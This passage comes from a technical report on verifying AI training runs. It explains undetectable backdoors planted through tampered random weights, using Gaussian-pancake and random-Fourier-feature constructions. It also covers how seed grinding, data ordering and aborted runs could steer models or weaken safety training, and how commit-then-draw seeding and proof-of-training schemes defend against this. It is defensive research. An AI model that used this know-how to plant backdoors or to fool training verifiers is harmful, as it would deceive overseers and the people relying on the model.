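Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, apply a similar formula to language models. They multiply the learning rate by the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each update, and adjust for early updates losing some of their effect as the model changes.

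To test when in training data have the most influence, researchers trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments), using each part of the data once. A tenth of the data was a mixture rich in computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, placing the code mixture in a different tenth of the run each time. They compared the models' losses on new text of the same kind.

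The best position was where a finished model had the lowest loss on its ordinary training data, a sign that it had retained those data best. If the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the run, the best position was before the drop. If the rate fell steadily to zero, the best position in Bergsma and colleagues' curves was slightly before the end. An earlier paper from the same group, *Straight to Zero* (2025), found that models fit the last data much too closely when trained at a constant rate, but not when the rate fell to zero.

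Bergsma and colleagues predicted the shape of these curves before training, with a correlation of about 0.98 in models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. A developer could use such a prediction to place its chosen data without trial runs, and a verifier could use it to decide which part of a transcript to check most closely.

### Which results apply to large language models?

Developers of large models already add selected data, such as mathematics or code, near the end of pretraining, a practice called midtraining. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that adding such data in this last stage, while the learning rate fell, made it 2.8 to 9.9 times as effective as using it for ordinary fine-tuning afterwards.

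Whether adding curated data late in training helps depends on the learning-rate schedule. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more curated data in the final 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell quickly, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually throughout. Llama 3 may be an extreme case. Ending training on mathematics problems helped the eight-billion-parameter model but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate close to zero.

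Some developers raise the learning rate again for the special data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) explains that midtraining needs a higher rate than the end of pretraining, although too high a rate harms the model's general abilities.

Large models can also forget early data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions at different stages of pretraining in six models with a billion parameters. The models could forget early text that did not appear again, so Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early. A developer might likewise put text that an agreement required early in training to weaken its effect, but a model that forgets a passage may still keep the behaviour it learned from it.

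So a developer can probably strengthen or weaken the effect of data on large models by changing when the model sees it, but the more dramatic results may not carry over. Ganesh and colleagues adjusted a tiny network that had already finished learning, and they mention no schedule for lowering its learning rate. LeDoux repeated the same order hundreds of times, whereas large models often see each pretraining example only once. Very small learning rates leave even less room for steering, since *Learning to Shuffle* (2026) found that they made different ways of shuffling almost indistinguishable.

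The easiest way to weaken safety training through data order may be to put the refusal examples first and the ordinary instructions last. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made models fulfil more unsafe requests, and a developer could try to get some of that effect by reordering the agreed data. A deliberate order might shift refusal rates further than the random orders that Chang and colleagues tried, but nobody seems to have tested this.

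A finished model may retain evidence of the order of its training data. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model on six datasets in turn and could recover the sequence from the model's internal activity. Another 30 epochs on all six datasets mixed did not erase the signal. This might help a verifier check the order of whole training stages, but the experiment did not test whether the signal would reveal the order of examples within a stage.

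## Can tampered random numbers hide a backdoor?

Besides arranging the data, a developer may be able to hide a backdoor in a model's random starting weights if it can choose them itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is possible for two simple kinds of model. In the proof, the developer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Nobody who inspects the finished model can find the backdoor in a practical amount of time, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

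In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

### Random Fourier features

The main construction uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007 that lets a simple model learn complicated patterns cheaply. The input is a list of numbers, $x$. From it the model computes many features, each of the form

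$$\phi(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\big)$$

where $g$ is a list of random numbers as long as $x$, and $b$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The product $g \cdot x$ means multiplying each number in $x$ by the matching number in $g$ and adding up the results. The model then computes a weighted total of the features and answers yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative.

Training adjusts only the weights in that total. The program draws every $g$ from a normal distribution at the start and never changes it.

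### What the backdoor key does

A dishonest developer first picks a secret list of numbers, the key $k$. It then draws each $g$ from a special distribution that puts $g \cdot k$ very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To use the backdoor, somebody adds the key to an input, and each feature becomes

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b) + 2\pi\, g \cdot k\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\big)$$

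The sign changes because $2\pi$ times a half-integer is an odd multiple of $\pi$, and shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of $\pi$ reverses its sign. For example, if $g \cdot x + b$ is 0.1, the feature is $\cos(0.2\pi)$, or about 0.81. If $g \cdot k$ is 3.5, adding the key changes the feature to $\cos(7.2\pi)$, or about −0.81.

Every feature reverses at once, so the total changes sign and the answer flips, unless the total was almost zero. This works for any weights that training produces, so the developer can train them honestly. The key can also be zero in most positions, so that it changes only a few of the input's numbers. But anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key by subtraction.

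### Why inspection fails

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *white-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing, even with all the weights and training data. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The tampered numbers contain a pattern. Along the direction of the key, the lists $g$ fall into thin, evenly spaced bands, whereas untampered lists form a smooth bell curve. In three dimensions the bands would look like a stack of thin layers, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". But an inspector doesn't know the key's direction, and along almost any other direction the tampered lists look like untampered ones.

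Telling the pancakes from untampered random numbers is a version of the *continuous learning with errors* problem (CLWE). In 2021, Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that a fast solution to CLWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for finding unusually short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of this lattice problem for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

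A fast backdoor detector would solve CLWE, because someone could use a set of suspicious lists as the $g$'s of a model, train the output weights and run the detector on the result. If lattice problems are hard, no such detector can exist.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries. Their model computed 1,200 features from 64 input numbers, and the key changed ten of those inputs. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for an honest one. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of its answers, or at least 99.8% after they made the bands thinner. None of their six statistical tests on the weights and outputs revealed a difference. But they warn that the hardness results apply only as the problem grows, so a cleverer search might find the backdoor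 in a model this small.

Their results also suggest that the key gives its holder less of an advantage than it seems to. A random fake key reversed about 49% of the answers, so somebody without the real key could presumably change most answers by trying a few random keys. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an efficient attacker can outperform the backdoor in this construction without the key.

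### Certified randomness

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could demand proof that the developer ran exactly the right algorithm on exactly the right data, and still receive a backdoored model. The proof would also have to cover the source of the random numbers. Checking a run's updates shows that the computation was correct, but not that the randomness was genuine.

They suggest several ways to meet the second requirement. The client could supply the random numbers, the developer could prove that it had drawn them correctly, or a group of servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. Each method would accompany a proof of correct computation, which takes the developer considerably more work than training alone. They also assume a standardized training algorithm, which an agreed recipe would provide.

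*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives another reason to treat randomness separately. It proves that backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot have the same kind of secrecy. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognize a trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with equally many can use the same procedure to learn the trigger. Finding those examples may still be difficult in practice. The proof assumes that the random numbers were chosen without regard to the trigger, and it doesn't cover direct edits to the weights. An agreement that fixes the data but lets the developer supply the random numbers would therefore still let the developer hide a backdoor much better than poisoned labels could.

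### Surviving gradient descent

The proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues cover random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The second proof relies on a different assumption, that hidden clusters in random networks of points are hard to find. In both cases the tampered numbers remain in the finished model exactly as the developer drew them. Ordinary training changes the starting weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that change.

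They did prove that another backdoor survives. It adds a checker for digital signatures to the network, but anyone who examines the weights can see the checker, and a recipe that specifies the network's structure would forbid it.

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks by keeping the first layer fixed while the later layers train normally. The first layer multiplies an input of $n$ whole numbers by a random matrix $A$ to get a shorter list of $m$ numbers. The developer picks a secret vector $z$, made up of 1s and −1s, and then draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

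$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x$ and $x+z$, and the model can barely tell the two inputs apart. Goldwasser and colleagues' key makes a model treat similar inputs differently, whereas this one makes it treat different inputs alike. An attacker could use it to get altered input past a filter.

This backdoor is *statistically* undetectable, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector find it. An honest random matrix very probably has vectors like $z$ too, but finding one is as hard as certain lattice problems. The dishonest developer avoids the search by choosing $z$ first and building the matrix around it. An inspector's advantage over guessing is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the guarantee is strong only if the first layer makes the input much shorter. In the researchers' test on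 pictures of clothing, that layer reduced 784 numbers to 256. The square root is 0.57, which guarantees very little. The researchers left a precise estimate for such sizes to future work.

The theorem also requires that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Developers of large language models normally train every layer, so the result doesn't apply to their models directly.

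Other researchers have hidden backdoors in more realistic networks by departing from ordinary training. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted them in two common types of image classifier, ResNet and Vision Transformer, by altering the weights after training. They conjecture that nobody can detect the change but don't prove it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) offers a proof for pretrained image classifiers, but Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy that has random noise added, rather than with the original. A verifier who repeated the declared training could catch either edit, because the weights wouldn't match. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers neural networks in general, but only if honest developers also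 scramble their models with a cryptographic technique that is still far from practical.

Nobody seems to have shown that a cryptographically hidden backdoor in the starting weights can survive normal training of every layer. Experiments by Chang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it can, since models that shared only their starting weights were no more alike in their jailbreaks than models that shared nothing. But those weights were random and untampered with, and a developer might be able to design weights whose effects better survive training.

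Tampering with the random numbers used during training doesn't have to survive training in the same way. Prabhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted backdoors through the random cropping and recolouring of training images without reducing accuracy. They also cite an attack that made a model unfair by controlling which neurons dropout switched off.

### Free numbers and short seeds

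All the backdoors hidden in random numbers require the developer to be able to choose those numbers individually. The first layer of Collins and colleagues' model contained 76,800 such numbers. A recipe can prevent this choice by requiring the developer to declare a short seed and expand it with a published generator. The verifier can then regenerate the numbers and compare them with those in the training transcript. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor stays hidden even if the developer reveals every random number used, but the developer would almost certainly have no short seed that produces those numbers.

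Searching for a suitable seed wouldn't help. In the less precise version of Collins and colleagues' backdoor, $g \cdot k$ had to lie within 0.1 of a half-integer, which happens by chance about one time in five. For a given key, the probability that all 1,200 lists meet this condition is $0.2^{1200}$, or about one in $10^{839}$. Trying all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, or many different keys of similar size, would make no practical difference. With the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, the numbers from an honest generator probably do have a suitable $z$, but finding it would be as hard for the developer as for anyone else.

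A developer that can choose only the seed is therefore limited to run selection, for both the starting weights and the data order.

The rule has to specify the generator as well as the seed. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, uses the Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors and a different generator on graphics processors, so the same seed gives different numbers on each. The rule also has to stop the developer from setting the generator's internal state directly. The Mersenne Twister's state is almost 20,000 bits long, and anyone who can set all of it can choose the first 624 outputs.

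Publishing a generator also isn't enough to make it trustworthy. Goldwasser and colleagues mention Dual EC DRBG, which was part of a US government standard and turned out to contain a backdoor.

### Weak seeding in common software

The default settings of machine learning software don't provide this kind of control. Prabhu and colleagues examined where popular packages get a seed if the user doesn't choose one:

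| Software | Default source of the seed |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | The operating system's random numbers, or the clock on 32-bit Windows |
| TensorFlow | The operating system's random numbers |
| Keras | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | A random number from 1 to 1 billion |
| JAX | None, so the user has to supply a seed |
| TensorFlow Federated (privacy noise) | The server's clock |

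Some of these defaults are easy for an outsider to exploit. TensorFlow Federated trains a model on data held by many participants and can add random noise to protect their privacy. If the clock counts in microseconds, an attacker who knows when the server started to within ten seconds has only ten million seeds to try. With the right seed, the attacker can reconstruct the noise and subtract it. Prabhu and colleagues also found no framework that tested its generators with a standard set of statistical tests.

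The proposed remedy, a tool called RNGGuard, works while a PyTorch program runs. If the program doesn't specify a generator, the tool supplies one with a fresh seed from the operating system. A slower mode also tests the numbers statistically. In one trial, a pass through the training data took 15 seconds without the tool, 22 seconds with it and 132 seconds with the statistical tests.

This makes it harder for outsiders to predict the seed or interfere with the random functions unnoticed, but a dishonest developer could remove the tool, alter it or give the program its own generator. Even a developer that used the tool as intended could discard a run and draw another seed. The verifier couldn't regenerate the numbers unless the program had recorded the seed. The statistical tests wouldn't help much either, because the tool checks bell-curve numbers with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which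 the backdoored weights of Collins and colleagues passed.

Protecting against outsiders and protecting against the developer can require opposite choices. A publicly known seed, such as the fixed text in Keras, is bad for security because an outsider can predict the whole run. For a verifier, it would be better than a fresh secret seed, because the verifier could regenerate every number and the developer would have had no say in choosing the seed.

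## Who should choose the seed, and when?

If a recipe ties every random number to one short seed, the developer's only remaining choice is the seed. How much that choice can steer the model depends on who makes it and what they know at the time.

Proofs of training don't settle this, because they take the seed as given. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that a certificate of computation attests that a certain output came from running a certain program on a certain input. In a training run, the output is the finished weights, and the input includes the seed and the data. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines a proof of training in the same way, requiring it to be valid for a commitment to "the data, the training randomness and the model". The developer can use any random numbers it has committed to. The proof therefore shows that these inputs produce these weights, but it doesn't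 rule out that the developer also tried other inputs.

### From proof of learning to proof of training data

Research on training transcripts began with a concern about theft. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, a way for a model's owner to show that it did the training. The owner keeps a transcript, and a verifier spot-checks it. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a history that leads to them, which was supposed to take at least as much work as real training.

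Other researchers soon found ways to forge a training history with little computation. A thief can pick a supposedly random starting point that is already close to the stolen weights, or design training examples whose gradients move the weights along the forged path. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces these attacks to the scheme's tolerance for small mismatches.

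Choi and colleagues address a harder problem, which they call *proof of training data*. Their scheme is meant to hold up even against a developer that spends more compute on forging a transcript than on training the model. They require a transcript to be *faithful*, meaning that the declared training produces the declared checkpoints, and *unique*, meaning that the developer can't find a different dataset that would produce the same weights if honestly trained on. Retraining a few segments tests whether a transcript is faithful. To make it unique, Choi and colleagues restrict the developer's choice of seed.

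### A seed made from the data

In their scheme, the developer computes the seed from the dataset:

$$s = H(h_1 \circ h_2 \circ \cdots \circ h_n \circ u)$$

Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the hashes of the training examples, $\circ$ joins strings end to end, and $u$ is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. One public generator expands $s$ into the starting weights, and another expands it into the data order. A verifier who has the data, or just the hashes, can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

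To design an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know the weights at that point in training. But under this scheme, adding the example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the position of every other example, so the weights the example was designed for never occur. The scheme also rules out an order built by gradient matching, as does any rule that derives the order from a short seed.

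A forger could still look for a seed whose starting weights lead to the stolen model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this search is hopeless for deep networks. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of just 20 neurons has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orderings, and training could end near any of them. The argument fails for linear models, where every starting point leads to the same solution.

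### Using memorization to check the order

The verifier also has to check that the developer really used the prescribed order. Repeating the whole run would show this, but at the full cost of training. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper sign. Just after a language model has trained on an example, it predicts that example unusually well, and the effect then fades. They measure it as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen data} - \text{loss on } d$$

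where $W$ is a checkpoint. If an example belongs to the segment between two checkpoints, $\mathcal{M}$ should jump from the first checkpoint to the second.

The test takes a sample of the examples that the seed assigns to a segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median training example. If the developer used some other order, about half of them should. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.2%, so the verifier can be fairly confident that the model saw these examples in this segment. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and in the Pythia models, where it was clearer in the larger ones.

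The new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The verifier samples 1% of the data and computes four losses for each sampled position: two for the segment's own examples, before and after the segment, and one each for other training data and unseen data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step, so the total is $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3}$. This excludes retraining. The main experiment had 18 segments, so each one the verifier retrained would add another 5.6%.

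The test can tell which segment an example belongs to but not its position there, so it could miss a change to the order within a segment. Segments in that experiment were 1,000 updates long, and the roughly 80 chosen batches used in the published backdoor experiments would easily fit in one. The developer could use only the examples assigned to that segment, and retraining it in the prescribed order should reveal the change. But a verifier who retrained one of the 18 segments at random would have only a 6% chance of picking the right one. Memorization was also weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

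Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests can miss small direct edits to the weights and small additions to the data, including examples that plant a backdoor. They note that the seed rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist when training starts. If the data arrive in large instalments, the developer can compute a new seed for each one.

### Seed grinding

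The number $u$ gives the developer about 4.3 billion seeds for every dataset. Choi and colleagues included it "to allow the Prover to run multiple experiments with different seeds". This fits their aim of catching a developer that lies about its data. A developer can select among runs without lying about the data, so run selection passes every test.

Deleting the number from the formula wouldn't help much, because the developer can get a new seed by changing the data slightly. Trying many permitted inputs until the rule gives a favourable seed is called *seed grinding*. In the one-weight example, a coin toss and a shuffle led to four possible models, and the developer wanted the one that ends at 6.5. Suppose that a hash of the dataset now decides both the toss and the shuffle, and that the hash of the original files leads to 3.5. The developer adds a space to the end of one document. The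 model learns nothing from the space, but the hash changes, and the result is now 4.5. Adding a second space changes the result to 6.5. The developer commits to the version with two spaces, trains once and submits a flawless transcript.

A developer who can choose the order of the files doesn't even need the spaces. The formula joins the hashes in the dataset's initial order, and 13 documents can be listed in 6.2 billion ways, more than there are 32-bit numbers.

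In a real network, the developer can't work out the final weights in advance, so grinding for a better model still takes one training run per seed. But it can read off the data order without training at all. Suppose that a post-training dataset has 10,000 examples and the developer wants certain ones to fall in the last tenth of the epoch:

| Examples that must fall in the last tenth | Share of seeds that do this | Expected number among all 32-bit seeds |
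|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.3 million |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 4 |
| 20 | About 1 in $10^{20}$ | Practically none |

A developer can therefore control where a handful of examples appear in the data order, but not where a whole category appears. If 1,000 of the 10,000 examples were refusals, the best of all 4.3 billion seeds would move their average position only from the middle of the epoch to about 55% of the way through. Seed grinding that uses little compute is most useful to a developer that already knows of a few especially influential examples.

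One version of ZkAudit has the same weakness. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, which is designed for companies that want to keep their data and weights secret. The company publishes commitments to both, along with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the weights came from training on the data without revealing either.

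In ZkAudit's main version, the order of the data comes from a public source of random numbers. An appendix replaces that source with a hash of the data itself. The company hashes each example into a commitment, hashes the commitments in pairs, and continues until one value is left, the root of a *Merkle tree*, which is used as the random numbers. ZkAudit sorts the commitments first, so listing the files in a different order doesn't change the root, but changing a single character does. For a million examples, computing the new root takes only about 20 further hashes. If the commitments contain random masks to keep the data secret, the company could also change the root by drawing a new mask, without changing the data.

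ZkAudit's security analysis assumes the hash function's outputs are random, and concludes that the company can't modify the order of the hashes. This is true of any one attempt, but the company could still make a million attempts and publish the last.

A root or a hash of the dataset is not a safe source of randomness in practice, because whoever prepares the files can grind, trying different versions until one gives a seed they want, before proposing them. It would be safe if the parties had agreed on the dataset byte for byte and neither could influence its exact form.

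### The "verifiably random" curves

Cryptographers have had a similar dispute about encryption standards. Many systems for encryption and digital signatures rely on an elliptic curve, an equation with fixed coefficients, and most users take the curve from a published standard. Whoever writes the standard could choose a curve with a weakness that only they know about. To allay this suspicion, several standards from 2000 onwards recommended curves whose coefficients are hashes of a published seed, and many of these standards called such curves "verifiably random".

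The BADA55 Research Team called this term deceptive. Others can verify only the hash computation, and a curve would pass that check even if its author had chosen the seed with no randomness. To show how much freedom such a rule leaves, the team generated about 250 curves by verifiable hashing.

In *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), the chance that a standard's author can find a weak curve follows the same formula as run selection. If the weakness affects one curve in a million and the author has a million curves to choose from, the chance is 63%. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses the resources needed to sabotage a standard this way. The version published a year later, *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (2015), notes that these depend heavily on the criteria by which the public accepts a curve. This work shows what a dishonest author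 could do, but it isn't evidence that any real standard's author did it.

A seed rule in an AI agreement would provide no assurance if no verifier recomputed the seed. The 2005 Brainpool standard described its curves as "verifiably pseudo-random" and explained how to generate them, but the BADA55 Research Team found that none of the curves below 512 bits had come from that procedure. Apparently nobody had tried to repeat it.

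An attacker who knows the weakness can presumably test a curve quickly, but testing a seed for a large model can take weeks on thousands of processors. Grinding is therefore a much smaller danger in pretraining than in post-training, where a developer might be able to run a hundred attempts.

### Commit first, draw afterwards

Grinding works because the developer knows the seed while it can still change the inputs. The remedy is to fix the inputs first and let chance decide later:

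1. The developer commits to the data, the code, the settings and, for post-training, the weights with which the stage begins. The code includes the random number generator.
2. The verifier registers the commitment, $c$, under a run number, $k$, and the two sides name the exact future moment of the draw.
3. At that moment, a source that neither side controls publishes a random value, $r$.
4. Both sides compute the seed, $s = H(c \circ r \circ k)$.
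5. The training program derives every random choice from $s$ and from nothing else.

The developer can still produce a million versions of the dataset before the first step, but it can't tell which one will be lucky because $r$ doesn't exist yet. Once $r$ exists, the commitment prevents any change. Including $c$ and $k$ in the hash gives two runs registered for the same draw unrelated seeds, so the developer can't study one to predict the other.

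The last step can fail through carelessness, for example if the program takes its starting weights from $s$ but lets the developer set a separate seed for dropout. The developer can then try many dropout seeds and keep the one they prefer. A safer method is to compute each further seed by hashing $s$ with a fixed label, such as "initialization", "data order" or "dropout". In reinforcement learning, the random numbers used to sample the model's answers can also come from $s$. This doesn't require the data to exist in advance, so the method can cover reinforcement learning, which the rule of Choi and colleagues can't.

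The main version of ZkAudit already uses the right sequence. The company publishes its data commitments, then takes the data order from a public, timestamped source, and then proves each update. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues included this partly because of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described, and they require the company to commit to using random numbers that will appear in the future. Proving the updates is still slow. For the largest image model they timed, proving an update on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, though checking the proof took only a hundredth of a second. However, committing to the data before drawing the order doesn't depend on such proofs, and works just as well with a training transcript and spot checks.

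If the recipe has several stages, each stage that starts from weights the developer has already trained needs its own seed, drawn after the developer commits to those weights. Otherwise the developer could look up the seed for the safety training and then choose whichever of several pretrained models would respond to it best.

### The party that reveals last

Two rivals who distrust every public source of randomness can choose the seed together. Suppose they need a number from 0 to 99. The developer secretly picks 58 and publishes a commitment to it. The verifier then announces 71. The developer reveals 58, and the seed is the last two digits of the sum, 29. The verifier couldn't aim for a particular result because it didn't know the developer's number, and the developer couldn't because it had committed before hearing the verifier's. If at least one side picks its number uniformly at random,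 the seed is uniformly random.

The toss is weakest just before the developer reveals its number, because the developer already knows that the seed will be 29 and the verifier does not. If the developer dislikes the result, it can claim a technical fault and ask for a new toss. When half of all seeds would suit it, a single restart raises its chance of getting a suitable seed from 50% to 75%.

The longer the deadline, the more the developer can learn before it has to answer. In a minute it can look at the data order, but in a month it can run the safety training and test the model before deciding whether to reveal its number. So the deadline has to be much shorter than any useful trial run, and failing to reveal the number has to count against the developer in the same way as a failed run.

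Having the verifier reveal last wouldn't remove the problem, because one of the two parties always learns the result first. A hostile verifier could block seeds that it expected to be good for its rival, although it would have less information for judging them unless it had the data and the code.

The operator of a public source is in the same position, since it may see the value early or withhold it. The two sides could hash together values from several sources, which would make the seed unpredictable as long as one operator was honest. But the last operator to publish could still compute the result and decide not to publish, unless it had committed to its value beforehand and the others could proceed without it.

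### Waiting, aborting and starting again

A public source that publishes once a minute produces 10,080 values a week. If the agreement requires only that the seed come from a public value published after registration, the developer can watch the values and start when it sees one it likes. About ten of a week's values would put three particular examples in the last tenth of the epoch. The registration therefore has to specify the exact value, for example the first one after noon on 3 March. The rules also need to specify in advance which value replaces it if the source is down at noon.

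Aborted runs are harder to deal with. A developer who dislikes a partly trained model could falsely report a machine failure and register again to get a new seed. Unlike secret grinding, this leaves a record, but honest developers' runs fail too, so the record alone doesn't prove cheating. Liu and Sharma's verifier in *Training Witnesses* is strict. It registers one attempt for each *nonce*, a number used only once, and rejects the attempt if the developer aborts it.

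Liu and Sharma adopted the rule to protect their spot checks. The system replays about 1% of updates, chosen by chance, so without the rule a dishonest developer could retrain until the checks missed every false update. They say this would take 100 full training runs on average, which they consider impractical. That estimate seems too optimistic. A 1% check misses a false update 99% of the time, so a developer with only one would usually get away with it on the first try. The developer would need 100 tries only if there were about 460 false updates. The ban on second attempts therefore provides more protection than the cost of training does.

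Rejecting every interrupted run would be harsh on a developer whose hardware breaks down in the second month of pretraining. A milder rule could let the developer resume from the last checkpoint with the original seed, since it would not get to draw a new one. A run that the developer abandons for good would still count as one of its runs. The rules for a register of runs would need to cover how many runs a developer may have and how anyone would know about runs it never registered.

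### Seeds from a blockchain

Zhao and colleagues take their seeds from a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers extend one block at a time. They want to pay people for training models instead of for solving the otherwise useless puzzles that secure Bitcoin. A cheat might submit a training task to which it already has the finished model and collect the reward without doing any work. To prevent this, the system computes the seed as

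$$\phi = H(\text{previous block} \circ \text{identity of the trainer})$$

Nobody knows the seed until the block exists, so a model trained before then will have used the wrong one. The trainer's identity is included to stop others from claiming the finished model as their own. The verifier then reruns randomly selected stages with the same seed and expects the same weights. Zhao and colleagues want to replace the old tolerance with these designated seeds, though they concede that a very small tolerance may have to remain because different machines round differently.

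The scheme suits its original purpose better than it would an agreement between rivals. Zhao and colleagues aim for *incentive security*, which means that somebody who wants to save compute shouldn't gain by cheating. A developer that steers its model by running the recipe many times uses more compute than an honest one, so it has a different motive. It could also get more seeds by waiting for the next block or, if nothing stops it, by registering under several identities.

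Participants can manipulate blocks to some extent. Someone who finds a valid block can withhold it if the resulting seed is unfavourable. They lose the reward for that block, but that may be a small price for influence over a leading AI model. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* similarly warns that it would be embarrassing to generate curves from "verifiably random" Bitcoin data and then learn that an attacker could have manipulated the data.

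### The verifiable sampler

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) focuses on fine-tuning that starts from a public model. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a manifest. The manifest lists the settings, the policy on seeds and any quotas, such as a maximum number of medical examples per epoch. A notary can record all three commitments. A zero-knowledge proof then covers each update. Each of these proofs took 17 to 31 seconds to produce, and the final proof for the whole run took less than 0.2 seconds to check.

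In public mode, the sampler, which picks the examples for each batch, computes every batch from a shared seed and the update number, so the verifier can recompute the entire order. This rules out a tailored order, but a developer who may choose the shared seed could still grind through seeds. The commitments before training would help only if the seed were chosen after them. Adding a random draw at that point would be simple, because the notary's record already provides a fixed time for it.

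Private mode is for developers that want to hide which examples they used and when, so the developer never reveals the seed. The verifier learns that every example came from the committed dataset and that the quotas hold, but can't recompute the order. A developer could therefore arrange the data as it liked within the quotas, unless the proof also covers where the seed came from and how the sampler used it to pick the examples. Akgül and colleagues suggest alternating between the modes, for instance by making every tenth epoch public. That would do little to stop a developer that arranged the data only in the private epochs.

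### Noise that only one side may know

Sometimes the random numbers have to stay secret, as in differentially private training, where anyone who knew the noise could subtract it. The noise then can't come from a public source, but a developer who chose it alone could pick favourable values. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) has the developer and an auditor sample the noise jointly, and its zero-knowledge proof covers both the noise and the random selection of examples. An image classifier trained this way was 91% accurate on CIFAR-10.

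A coin toss can produce a secret result if the developer never opens its commitment. In the example above, the developer would keep the 58 to itself and prove in zero knowledge that it had added the verifier's 71 and used the sum. The verifier would then know the number was fair without knowing what it was. Rival states could use the same method for the seed of a training run if they didn't want third parties to reconstruct it.

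*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) draws such noise separately for every weight. The developer commits to a weight, both sides generate a commitment to a noise value, and they can then add the two commitments without opening either. They repeat this in every phase of training, and a dataset of a million examples requires 20 phases, so a model with a billion weights would need 20 billion joint draws. Starting weights and data order need only one jointly drawn seed, which a public generator can expand into all the random values required.

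These schemes control the noise but not the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that in *Confidential-DPproof* the developer necessarily chooses the training data, and suggests that independent people could sign the individual records. The security model also allows for a developer who cheats in any way it can, but the auditor is assumed to follow the protocol, even if it is curious. Two rival states would probably want protection against a dishonest auditor as well.

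### What Training Witnesses constrains

*Training Witnesses* leaves the choice of seed almost entirely to the developer. Its system records a hash of the starting state and of the update program, a commitment to every batch, and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after each update. On the largest model tested, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma designed the system to catch undeclared data, including small additions that Choi and colleagues' memorization tests often miss.

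Part of the design would give a seed rule the kind of control that the last step of commit-then-draw needs. The system extracts the update program in compiled form, with all its inputs declared, and limits its size. This makes it hard for the developer to slip in a hidden source of random numbers, or a program so large that it contains data of its own.

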